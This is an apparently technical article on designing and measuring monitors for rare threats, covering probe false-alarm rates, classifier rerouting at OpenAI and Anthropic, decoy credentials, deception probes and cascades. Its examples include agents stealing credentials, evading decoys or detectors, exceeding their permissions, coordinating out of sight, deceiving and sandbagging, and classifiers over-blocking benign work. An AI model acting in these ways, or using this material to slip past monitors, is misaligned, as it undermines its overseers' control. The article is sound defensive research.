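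| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first probe averaged over the whole prompt, which diluted the harmful part so much that it missed nearly every long attack. The second probe used the highest-scoring tokens and missed none of these attacks, but it flagged four fifths of the harmless long prompts because a million tokens gave it so many chances of a stray high score. This is an extreme case, since other probes that used the highest-scoring tokens did much better. The third probe, which DeepMind selected for further tests, averages over short windows and takes the highest result, which limits both dilution and false alarms from stray high scores.

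The selected probe did worse on conversations with several turns. It flagged 11.5% of harmless security conversations and missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns. The published rates for the harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 of them and that the probe flagged seven. With so few conversations, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

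Kramár and colleagues estimate that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. They also tried a cascade in which the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score always triggers a second check.

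The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the error rates above come from test sets. A false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 70,000 false alerts a day at the hypothetical chatbot. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alert.

### Legitimate requests, blocked or rerouted

With current models, a flagged request often goes to a less capable model instead of a person. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a reasoning model that then decides whether the content is dangerous. It also reports the reasoning model's precision, a figure that is rarely published. The reasoning model had a precision of 37.1% and a recall of 77.8% on test prompts, and a precision of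 24.1% and a recall of 88.8% on the coding model's replies.

OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including borderline cases and harmful examples that an earlier version had missed, so precision on live traffic could be quite different. The system card doesn't give the share of harmful prompts in the test. If it was 20%, the figures imply that the monitor flagged about a third of the harmless ones. OpenAI accepts the low precision to get high recall.

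OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page tells developers that flagged requests may go to GPT-5.2, an older model. It says this should affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no number. Some checks apply to a whole account, so a security researcher whose work looks suspicious may have to verify their identity to get the newer model back.

Anthropic has been more open about deliberately blocking harmless requests. It sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that can serve attack or defence, such as developing exploits. They should allow most low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, and all benign ones, such as debugging. In practice they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)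 calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. It also reports that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The margin was wider still in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was delaying release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's own tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Much of the original problem therefore came from the definition of the threat class. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists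 have gained much less than students and patients.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with revised cybersecurity safeguards. Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes the company as expecting about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Kelly describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but an intervention can also be a correct block. Anthropic says the new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on its Claude Opus 5 model.

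Both percentages describe a change without giving the starting point. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 1,000 blocked requests to 150, or from 1,000,000 to 150,000. Outside testers provide some absolute figures for Fable 5 before these changes. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by Artificial Analysis, the model handed about 8% of benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, to Claude Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Nobody asking benchmark questions intends harm, but difficult science questions are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic, so the 8% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

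### From the analyst to the user

When a monitor blocks requests automatically, analysts don't have to review a queue of alerts. If the invented chatbot refused 0.05% of its 10 million daily conversations, or 5,000 a day, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 104 analysts. Automatic blocking avoids that work, but if each user spends three minutes rewording a harmless request, users together lose up to 250 hours a day. People whose work resembles the threat, such as biologists and security researchers, lose the most time.

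The form of a block affects how much it burdens the user. OpenAI warns some users that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and offers a faster but less capable model. A refusal burdens the user more than a delay, and a hidden intervention may be worse still because the user doesn't know to try something else. Anthropic at first used invisible safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, the company said that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives, but that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff". It has since made them visible.

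Automatic blocking also makes it harder to measure a monitor's precision. When analysts review alerts, they record verdicts that a team can use to calculate precision, but a blocked request has no verdict unless someone checks it later. OpenAI lets users report mistaken rerouting, but many won't, and some who do may be attackers.

### What the developers published and left out

| Monitor | Volume | Precision | Recall | Human review time | Harmless test traffic |
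|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding agents | Tens of millions of records, about 1,000 moderate alerts | Not given | Caught all cases that staff reported, number not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex | "A very small portion of traffic" rerouted | 37.1% on prompts, 24.1% on replies, in a hard test | 77.8% and 88.8% in the same test | Not given | Borderline cases, number not given |
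| Sharma and colleagues | Refusals up 0.38 points | Not given | Over 95% of test jailbreaks refused | Not given | Live traffic, verdicts not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 5.5% escalated, 0.05% refused | Not given | No rate for live traffic | Not given | WildChat and live traffic |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology reroutings down 85%, cybersecurity interventions down 60% | Not given | Close to 100% for Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own cybersecurity test | Not given | Real requests to find software flaws |
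| Kramár and colleagues | Not given | Not given | 91% on short attacks, 97% on long ones, 74% over several turns | Not given | 0.7% of ordinary prompts flagged, 1.2% of long ones, 7% to 11% of security-related ones |

Developers could estimate the missing precision figures to within about three percentage points by having experts judge a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests. At ten minutes each, this would take only 167 hours, or about 21 working days for one person. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the experts would have to read users' conversations. For its tests on software flaws, Anthropic instead had a language model grade the sampled requests, using a method meant to protect users' privacy, but the accuracy of such an estimate would depend on how often the grading model is wrong about the same borderline requests that the classifier misclassifies.

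## What would make a detector fire on only one kind of threat?

Most of the developers' monitors described above start from a definition of the harm they should catch. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows why this helps. Suppose a developer knows how common each kind of event x is among threats and among harmless events. Of all detectors with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest recall flags the events with the highest values of

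p(x | threat) / p(x | harmless)

Each kind of event that the detector flags catches some threats and uses up some of the allowed false positives. The developer should start with the kind that catches the most threats per false positive, then keep adding the next best until reaching the false positive limit. The table gives invented figures for a coding agent.

| Agent's action | Share of harmless actions | Share of threats | Ratio |
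|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the project's tests | 20% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Deletes old log files | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Opens its first COBOL project | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Sends a password to an unknown address | 0.01% | 90% | 9,000 |

A density-based OOD detector uses only p(x | harmless). It flags whatever is rare in ordinary use, which is the best strategy only if a threat is equally likely to take any form. It gives the COBOL project and the password the same score because harmless agents do both equally rarely. It ranks the COBOL project above the deleted log files, although the deletion is better evidence of a threat.

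### A million actions, ten threats

Suppose the company's agents perform a million actions, ten of which are threats. In the earlier calculation, a MOOD monitor flagged 2.9% of harmless actions when 2% of harmless traffic was novel. A novelty detector with the same rate would raise about 29,000 false alerts. If it also had that monitor's 45% recall, it would catch four or five of the threats. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each would take over 4,800 hours.

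A detector that flags only passwords sent to unknown addresses catches nine of the ten threats and raises about 100 false alerts. Reviewing all the alerts takes 18 hours. Precision is still only 8%, because multiplying odds of 1 to 99,999 by a likelihood ratio of 9,000 gives odds of only about 1 to 11.

In practice, the developer has to estimate both percentages, often by training a classifier on examples of threats and harmless events. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an event a probability f of being a threat, the estimated ratio is f / (1 − f). A score of 0.999 then gives a ratio of 999, but this estimate is reliable only if the classifier is accurate at such extreme values, which takes a lot of data to check.

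The lemma also covers only the threat that the developer described. An attacker who splits the password into pieces, or hides it in a picture, may produce events with a much lower ratio. A detector for one threat class will also miss other classes, so an operator needs a separate way to watch for them.

### What the developer has to supply

The developer first needs a definition of the threat class precise enough that two reviewers would reach the same answer on the same case. For example, "an agent sends a working credential to a destination that neither the user nor the company has approved" is a better definition than "data theft", which is too vague. Under this definition, sending an expired password doesn't count, and neither does sending a working one to the company's own cloud account.

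Whether an alert about deception is correct depends on how deception is defined. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a character. A model that gives false medical information while playing a medieval physician is lying under this definition. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) labels a model honest when it plays a medieval peasant, because its false statements come from the character's limited knowledge. An alert about such a character could be a correct detection in one study and a false alarm in the other.

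Small scoring choices also matter. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in several ways. The answers came from models whose fine-tuning might have made them misbehave. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which language model judged the answers and whether a score at the cut-off counted. A team that doesn't fix these choices could triple its measured base rate without any change in the models.

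*Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson's 2010 paper on machine learning in intrusion detection, recommends a clear threat model and a narrow task, partly because learning algorithms are better at finding more of what they have already seen than at recognising new kinds of attack. The paper also describes a "semantic gap" between a detector's finding that some activity is abnormal and the operator's need to know whether it is an attack.

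Closing that gap requires evidence tied to the harm itself. For the stolen password, such evidence includes a match between the transmitted text and a working credential, a destination missing from the approved list, and no request from the user to send it. An unusual hour or a new programming language shows only that something is odd. If one piece of evidence has a ratio of 100 and another has a ratio of 90, their combined ratio is 9,000, as long as they occur independently both among threats and among harmless events. A shared harmless cause breaks this assumption. For example, a new backup service could send credentials to an unlisted address every night, so credential matches and unlisted destinations would often appear together.

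Developers next need examples of the threat. Real ones are usually scarce, so they ask testers to carry out the harmful action or have a language model write synthetic cases, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. Checking recall takes few examples. If a detector catches all of 29 independent cases, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall on such cases is at least 90%. It is harder to tell whether real threats resemble the test cases. Catching 29 passwords sent as plain text doesn't show that the detector would catch encoded ones.

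For some threats, nobody has examples that they can verify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is true of strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve some goal. A detector trained on simpler lies might also recognise strategic ones, but researchers currently have no way to test whether it does. The paper argues that evidence that it does is necessary before anyone takes a costly step based on the detector's output, such as pausing a deployment.

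The developer also needs two kinds of harmless data. One is look-alikes, which share some features of the threat. For example, an agent might send a new password to the company's own cloud account or upload a tutorial containing a fake key. The other is benign novelty, meaning harmless activity that is new to the monitor, such as the first COBOL project or the first conversation in Icelandic. Both belong in the training data, so the detector learns to ignore them, and in the test data, so the developer can check whether it has.

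The test data should contain different kinds of novelty from the training data. Otherwise a detector could pass by learning to ignore the specific novelties in its training data, as the MOOD monitor largely did after its developers added 20 Swahili conversations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), for example, rewrote honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, trained some probes with four of them, including pirate and poetic, and kept the other four for testing.

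The same cases can appear in both the training and test sets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. Removing them lowered the best monitor's recall only from 71.9% to 70.7% at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms.

Once the data is ready, the developer can set the threshold from the review budget, using the formula given earlier. It may also help to train the detector for the low false positive rates at which it will operate. In an exploratory test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, training a monitor to do well at false positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at the 10% threshold from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt for a 5% threshold reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method isn't yet dependable.

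Finally, the alert should include its evidence. For the password, it could name the credential, the file the agent read it from and the destination, and quote the user's last request. A reviewer could then settle many cases without opening another system. The label on Target's alert in 2013, "Malware.binary", gave the company's analysts much less information.

### Three hundred thousand silent events

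A developer who claims a very low false positive rate needs a lot of harmless events to support it. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent harmless events is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives approximately

n = 3 / F

To support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a detector has to stay silent on about 300,000 representative harmless events. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The test needs about 474,000 events if the detector raises one false alarm, and about 775,000 if it raises three. The developer should fix the size of the test beforehand, because adding events until the result looks good will sometimes produce a pass by luck.

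A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 200,000 events, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test with no false alarms in 300,000 events. A developer who wants a good chance of passing has to run a larger test that allows a few false alarms.

Reviewing the test takes less time than its size suggests. Only an event that raises an alarm can be a false positive, so reviewers can measure the false-positive rate on live traffic by checking just the alarms. They can count every event that raised no alarm as harmless, because threats are too rare to change the total noticeably. Checking the alarms isn't enough to measure recall, because missed threats don't raise any.

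The chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would reach 300,000 in about 43 minutes. Those conversations would all come from one time of day, when much of the world is asleep, so sampling over several weeks would be better. A company whose agents perform 2,000 actions a day would need 150 days, and by then it might have changed its agents or tools.

The events also have to be independent. A thousand steps from one task are much weaker evidence than single steps from a thousand tasks, because one feature of the task can affect every step. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a monitor on an agent that worked in a web browser. The 173 completed test runs produced 2,237 scores, but many runs were variations on the same task. Only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for setting the threshold. Limiting the false positive rate to 10% requires 29, and limiting it to 5% requires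 59, so the study set no threshold. Without one, the monitor raised no alarms, and the paper rightly doesn't count this as a false positive rate of zero.

### When traffic changes

The rule of three applies only to traffic like that in the test. Suppose a company's test shows that its detector flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless events. The company then introduces a new tool that accounts for 1% of its traffic, and the detector flags 1 in 100 of the tool's harmless events. The tool alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall false positive rate, ten times the limit from the test.

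*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The probe's alarm threshold was supposed to keep false alarms within 10%. Calibration on 100 harmless cases indicated with 95% confidence that the true rate was at most 8.9%. In the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a result at least this bad. The two sets involved different tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold.

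Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their CRC Monitor, named after a technique called conformal risk control, uses a second model that gives a safety score at each step of an answer or conversation. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer tries many values on n harmless examples, counts the examples k that each value would wrongly flag, and picks the highest value for which

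(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false positive rate. The extra 1 allows for bad luck in the calibration data. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the monitor may wrongly flag nine of them, because (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 1%.

This formula keeps the false alarm rate within the limit only on average, across all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require 99,999 harmless examples with no false alarm. But about 37% of calibration sets of that size would produce a threshold whose true rate exceeds the limit, offset by others well below it. A developer who calibrates once can't know which kind of set they have. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 5%, the developer again needs at least 300,000 examples.

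Both versions assume that future traffic comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, so neither would have protected the company that introduced a new tool. They also limit the false positive rate without guaranteeing any recall. A developer with enough threat examples can reverse the method to limit missed threats instead, but then the false positive rate has no guaranteed limit and depends on how well the score separates threats from harmless traffic.

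The approach works with any safety score, but a poor score leads to a poor monitor. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares the approach with e-valuator, a more complex method, at a false positive limit of 20%. At each step, e-valuator estimates how much better the scores so far fit unsafe examples than safe ones. This quantity is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applied to a series of scores.

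| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions to maths problems, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Wrong solutions to maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm, a set of harmful answers | 99.5% | about the same | 14% | about the same |
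| Conversations with people trying to provoke harm | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

In the FineHarm test, the scores came from a model trained on similar data. In the last test, they came from Llama Guard, which wasn't trained for that task. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap in recall to this difference in training, and recommend designing scores for the specific use.

The near ties are consistent with the lemma, which favours the ratio but assumes that the developer knows it exactly. E-valuator has to estimate the ratio from data, whereas a single threshold leaves less to estimate. In one of the maths tests, a version of e-valuator exceeded its permitted false positive rate at limits of 5% and 10%.

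All these limits are far too high for monitoring rare threats. With enough data, the formula works equally well for lower limits, but the scores may not separate threats from harmless conversations at them.

### Decoy credentials

An operator can also create a decoy credential, which is a fake password or access key that looks real but has no legitimate use. The operator places it where an intruder or a misbehaving agent might look, and raises an alert if anyone tries to log in with it. Because harmless activity should almost never involve the decoy, p(x | harmless) is close to zero by design, and a single attempt is strong evidence of a threat. The operator doesn't need data from past attacks to train a detector.

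Backup software, antivirus scanners and coding agents that search a whole folder can all open a file containing a decoy, so a detector that alerts whenever the file is read will raise false alarms. Trying to log in with the decoy is much better evidence of unauthorised access, although it can have innocent causes too. A developer might ask an agent to check which keys in an old project still work. In a test of hacking skills, an agent that tries a password it has found may be doing exactly what the testers asked.

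Decoys also show a reviewer where to start. If each decoy is stored in only one place, an attempted login with it reveals which file or machine somebody has searched, so the alert can include that location without further analysis.

The recall of decoy credentials depends on how the intruder behaves. If ten of the 100 credentials on a system are decoys and an intruder can't tell which, trying one at random has a 10% chance of setting off an alert. Trying five different credentials raises the chance to 42%, and trying 20 raises it to 90%. An attacker who already has a working password may never touch a decoy, and an agent that has read the company's security notes may know which ones to avoid. The operator could add more decoys or make them more convincing, but that also increases the chance that an employee will use one by mistake.

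### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to isolate because it leaves no single observable trace. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built an influential probe meant to detect a model's intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method and builds on it. Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They recorded the model's activations on each statement, leaving out the last few tokens so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. They then trained a linear classifier on these activations to tell which instruction the model had received.

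The probe did well on quite different cases, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly in a safety evaluation. But Natarajan and colleagues note that it sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

Gupta and colleagues examined those false positives using harmless responses that superficially resemble deception. In some, the model was openly sarcastic or had been told to give only wrong answers. In others, it translated a deceptive sentence or recited one as an actor rehearsing a scene. Two probes from the 2025 study often had high false positive rates on these responses. The probes seem to react to falsehood or a deceptive setting, whether or not the model is trying to mislead anyone. A company whose users write fiction with its chatbot would therefore get many false alarms.

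Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the features that such probes rely on instead of truth, using tests that set truth against another feature. One test asks the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer and miss the wrong one. Another test shows the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, which makes such answers more likely. A third gives the model a character who privately believes something false.

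Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of these three tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. This suggests that adding the right look-alikes to the training data can remove a known confusion. But the same team designed the tests and the probe, and there may be other confusions that the team didn't test for.

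Narrowing the definition might also help. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. Using Gemma 2 9B, they trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer, the training facts or the tokens used.

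| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair of instructions | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know. The original instructions scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should choose a probe to match the kind of deception that concerns them. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since different types of deception have different distributions p(x | threat) and so need different detectors.

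The 0.797 figure somewhat overstates what an operator could achieve, because the researchers tried every probe on each dataset and reported the best one, while an operator has to choose a probe before seeing the results. However, in tests with synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception often beat the original probe. Training directly on examples from a dataset worked far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. An operator could hope for similar results with many examples that closely match the real threat, but such examples are rarely available for deception.

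Even a detector with a high AUROC may miss most threats when its false positive rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on agents that use tools under pressure. The researchers replayed records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. These rates are per turn, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher over a whole session.

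A probe with these error rates could flag cases for a second monitor to examine, as in Anthropic's cascade. Sending its alerts straight to people would make sense only where deception was fairly common or there were few sessions.

### Alerts only when errors rise

Drift detectors can also target harmful changes. The detectors that Singh tested raise an alert when the data change, whether or not the change matters. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) instead propose an alert based on a model's error rate. The operator chooses how much the error rate may rise, and the test treats any change that keeps it within that limit as benign.

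The method compares two cautious estimates. From labelled data collected before deployment, the operator calculates an upper bound U on the original error rate. As labelled results arrive from live use, the operator keeps updating a lower bound L on the current error rate. The test raises an alert when

L > U + tolerance

Suppose the model made errors in 10% of 1,000 earlier cases and the upper bound on its error rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the detector raises an alert once the data show that the current error rate is above 17.5%.

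Recalculating an ordinary confidence bound every day causes the same problem as running many drift tests. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated checks soon pushed the false alarm rate above its intended 10%. Their method uses bounds that hold simultaneously at every point in time, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level however often the operator checks. A Bonferroni correction would also work, but it would delay the detection of real problems.

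They tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags across others, and shifted others sideways or up and down. To a person, the shifted digits look the least damaged, yet they were the only ones that consistently caused a harmful rise in errors. In another test, which added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently caused a harmful rise. A novelty detector could easily have ranked these changes in the wrong order.

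Later methods have the same goal. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that, on average, detects large increases in error sooner than small ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that also limits the probability of a false alarm and is designed to raise correct alarms sooner.

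Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs correct labels for at least some of the live data, though they may arrive late. A model that predicts tomorrow's demand can be checked against the recorded demand, but someone has to judge whether each of a chatbot's answers was right. Some of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations used 2,000 labelled cases after the change, which would take one reviewer about 42 working days at ten minutes each.

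The test also tracks an average, so it can miss serious harm in a small part of the traffic. If errors rise from 10% to 100% for 1% of users, the overall rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, well within a tolerance of five points. Harmful conversations are rarer still, and a hundred in 10 million would change the average by 0.001 percentage points.

For an operator worried about rare threats, the test may be more useful for checking the monitor itself. Reviewers already give a verdict on each alert they open, so labels for a random sample of alerts take no extra work. The operator could track the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss and get a warning when it rises by more than, say, five percentage points. That would reveal a new source of false alarms, such as a newly installed tool, but not a new kind of threat that the monitor misses, because nobody reviews events that raise no alert.

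## How can unknown threats be watched for without overwhelming analysts?

A threat-specific detector can miss a new kind of threat, so reviewers get no alert to investigate. A detector for passwords sent to unknown addresses raises no alert when agents exchange notes on an improvised message board, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach. An attacker who learns which detectors a company runs can choose a method that none of them covers. Nobody has examples of a new threat until it has happened, and by then it may have done its damage. A lack of alerts can mean either that there are no threats or that the detectors can't recognise them. Guard models cover a broader range of threats than most specific detectors, but they also missed most of the unfamiliar failures in the MOOD benchmark.

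### Missed attacks and unread alerts

One response is to keep detectors sensitive and accept the extra work for analysts. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious commands for 16 Windows tools, including certutil and bitsadmin, the two that Codex used to download Python. On test data, the classifiers averaged 99.8% precision and 99.0% recall. On a live stream of commands from clients' computers, they raised far more false alarms than expected, which Stamp attributes to the low base rate of malicious commands. Stamp still argues that analysts should sift through more false alarms rather than risk missing a real attack.

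In the same passage, Stamp warns that analysts will probably be flooded with alerts, and advises against turning every match into an alert without at least some filtering, such as a list of commands known to be harmless. So Stamp wants a sensitive detector whose matches are filtered before they reach analysts.

*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how Google keeps large online services running, puts more weight on the attention of the people who read the alerts. When urgent alerts come too often, people start to skim or ignore them, and sometimes ignore a real one. High recall doesn't help if nobody reads the alerts.

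A simple formula can compare the two positions:

expected cost = T × L × (1 − R × r) + A × r × c

T is the number of threats a day, L is the loss from each missed threat, and R is the monitor's recall. A is the number of alerts, r is the share of alerts that someone reads, and c is the cost of reading one. The formula optimistically assumes that reviewers recognise every real threat they read about.

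The table applies it to the invented chatbot, which has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. The sensitive monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The strict one has 50% recall but raises 400 false alerts a day. Each review costs $10.

| Monitor | Alerts read | Threats found | Daily cost if L = $1,000 | Daily cost if L = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, team reads 500 alerts | 500 of 100,089 | 0.45 | $105,000 | $99.6 million |
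| Sensitive, team reads everything | 100,089 | 90 | $1.01 million | $11.0 million |
| Strict, team reads everything | 450 | 50 | $54,500 | $50.0 million |

If the team can read only 500 alerts, the strict monitor is cheaper no matter how much a missed threat costs. If the company will pay for enough reviewers to read every alert, the sensitive monitor becomes cheaper once a missed threat costs more than about $25,000. Stamp's position therefore makes sense where the stakes are high and the company can have enough reviewers, which for this chatbot means more than 2,000 people working each day.

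When there are several kinds of threat, the operator adds up the first term for each. A company with only threat-specific detectors has zero recall on undefined kinds of threat, so it bears the full loss from them. Adding an anomaly detector doesn't help much if people read its alerts at random. Suppose ten of the chatbot's daily threats are of an undefined kind, and a detector catches 45% of them while flagging 2.9% of harmless conversations, as the MOOD monitor with two anomaly scores did in the earlier calculation. A team that reads 50 of the resulting 290,000 alerts a day would find one of these threats about every three and a half years.

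### Two detectors in a row

A cascade could provide the filter Stamp asks for. Suppose the first stage has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the second stage, which examines only what the first flagged, has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, the operator can multiply:

recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false positive rate = 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 in 100,000

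The two stages are unlikely to make independent errors, because harmless conversations that confuse one detector tend to confuse the other. A chemistry student's question about nerve agents could set off both. The important measure is how many of the first stage's false alarms the second stage passes on.

| Share of the first stage's false alarms that the second passes on | False alerts per 100,000 harmless conversations | False alerts a day at the chatbot |
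|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent errors) | 5 | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50% (the most that is possible here) | 500 | 50,000 |

The second stage's false positive rate on ordinary traffic is 0.5% in every row, so a developer has to test that stage on harmless conversations that the first stage flagged to find out which row applies. Correlation affects recall less. With these two detectors, recall must be between 85% and 90%, and it reaches 90% if the first stage detects every threat that the second detects.

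Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code works in two stages. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the company's account, gives error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. On 10,000 real tool calls, the false positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage and 0.4% for both, so the second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. Adding the second stage also made the monitor miss more threats. The share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than it should, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

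With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Still, the gap between real and synthetic cases is a reason to be careful with recall measured on synthetic threats.

An operator could watch for unknown threats by putting a broad anomaly detector first and having a language model judge whether each unusual case looks harmful. If a narrow classifier came first instead, the second stage couldn't recover any threat the classifier missed. Putting the broad detector first still depends on the language model recognising a kind of harm that its instructions don't describe.

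### Models that investigate for analysts

Software can also take over part of the analyst's job, and it doesn't get tired. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but Anthropic reports that its automatic monitor's block rate didn't change with session length. A monitor with a steady block rate could still be making the same mistakes throughout, so operators also need evidence that it is accurate in real use.

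That evidence is thin. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 records on the use of AI to screen security alerts, including 87 core studies with original results. Only nine of the 87 used real SOC data or a working deployment, while 65 relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations and 13 on limited or simplified evidence. One study tested its method in more than one environment.

The nine studies are weaker evidence than they sound. Four are by some of the survey's own authors, who disclose this and had colleagues without a conflict of interest grade them. One counted alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre but didn't test a remedy. Another, an unreviewed field study, looked at how 45 analysts used GPT-4, mostly to make sense of commands and to write and edit text. In Microsoft's trial of its own assistant on 149 novices, those who had it worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate,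 but participants knew whether they had it. That leaves two peer-reviewed tests of a remedy by other researchers. Ndichu and colleagues also found very few negative results, which suggests that failed attempts go unpublished.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes the largest deployment with published figures, a system that looks for attack steps that other detectors missed. The system starts from an incident (a group of related alerts) that another Microsoft system has marked as a priority. It then collects events involving the same users, devices and addresses, and arranges them in a timeline.

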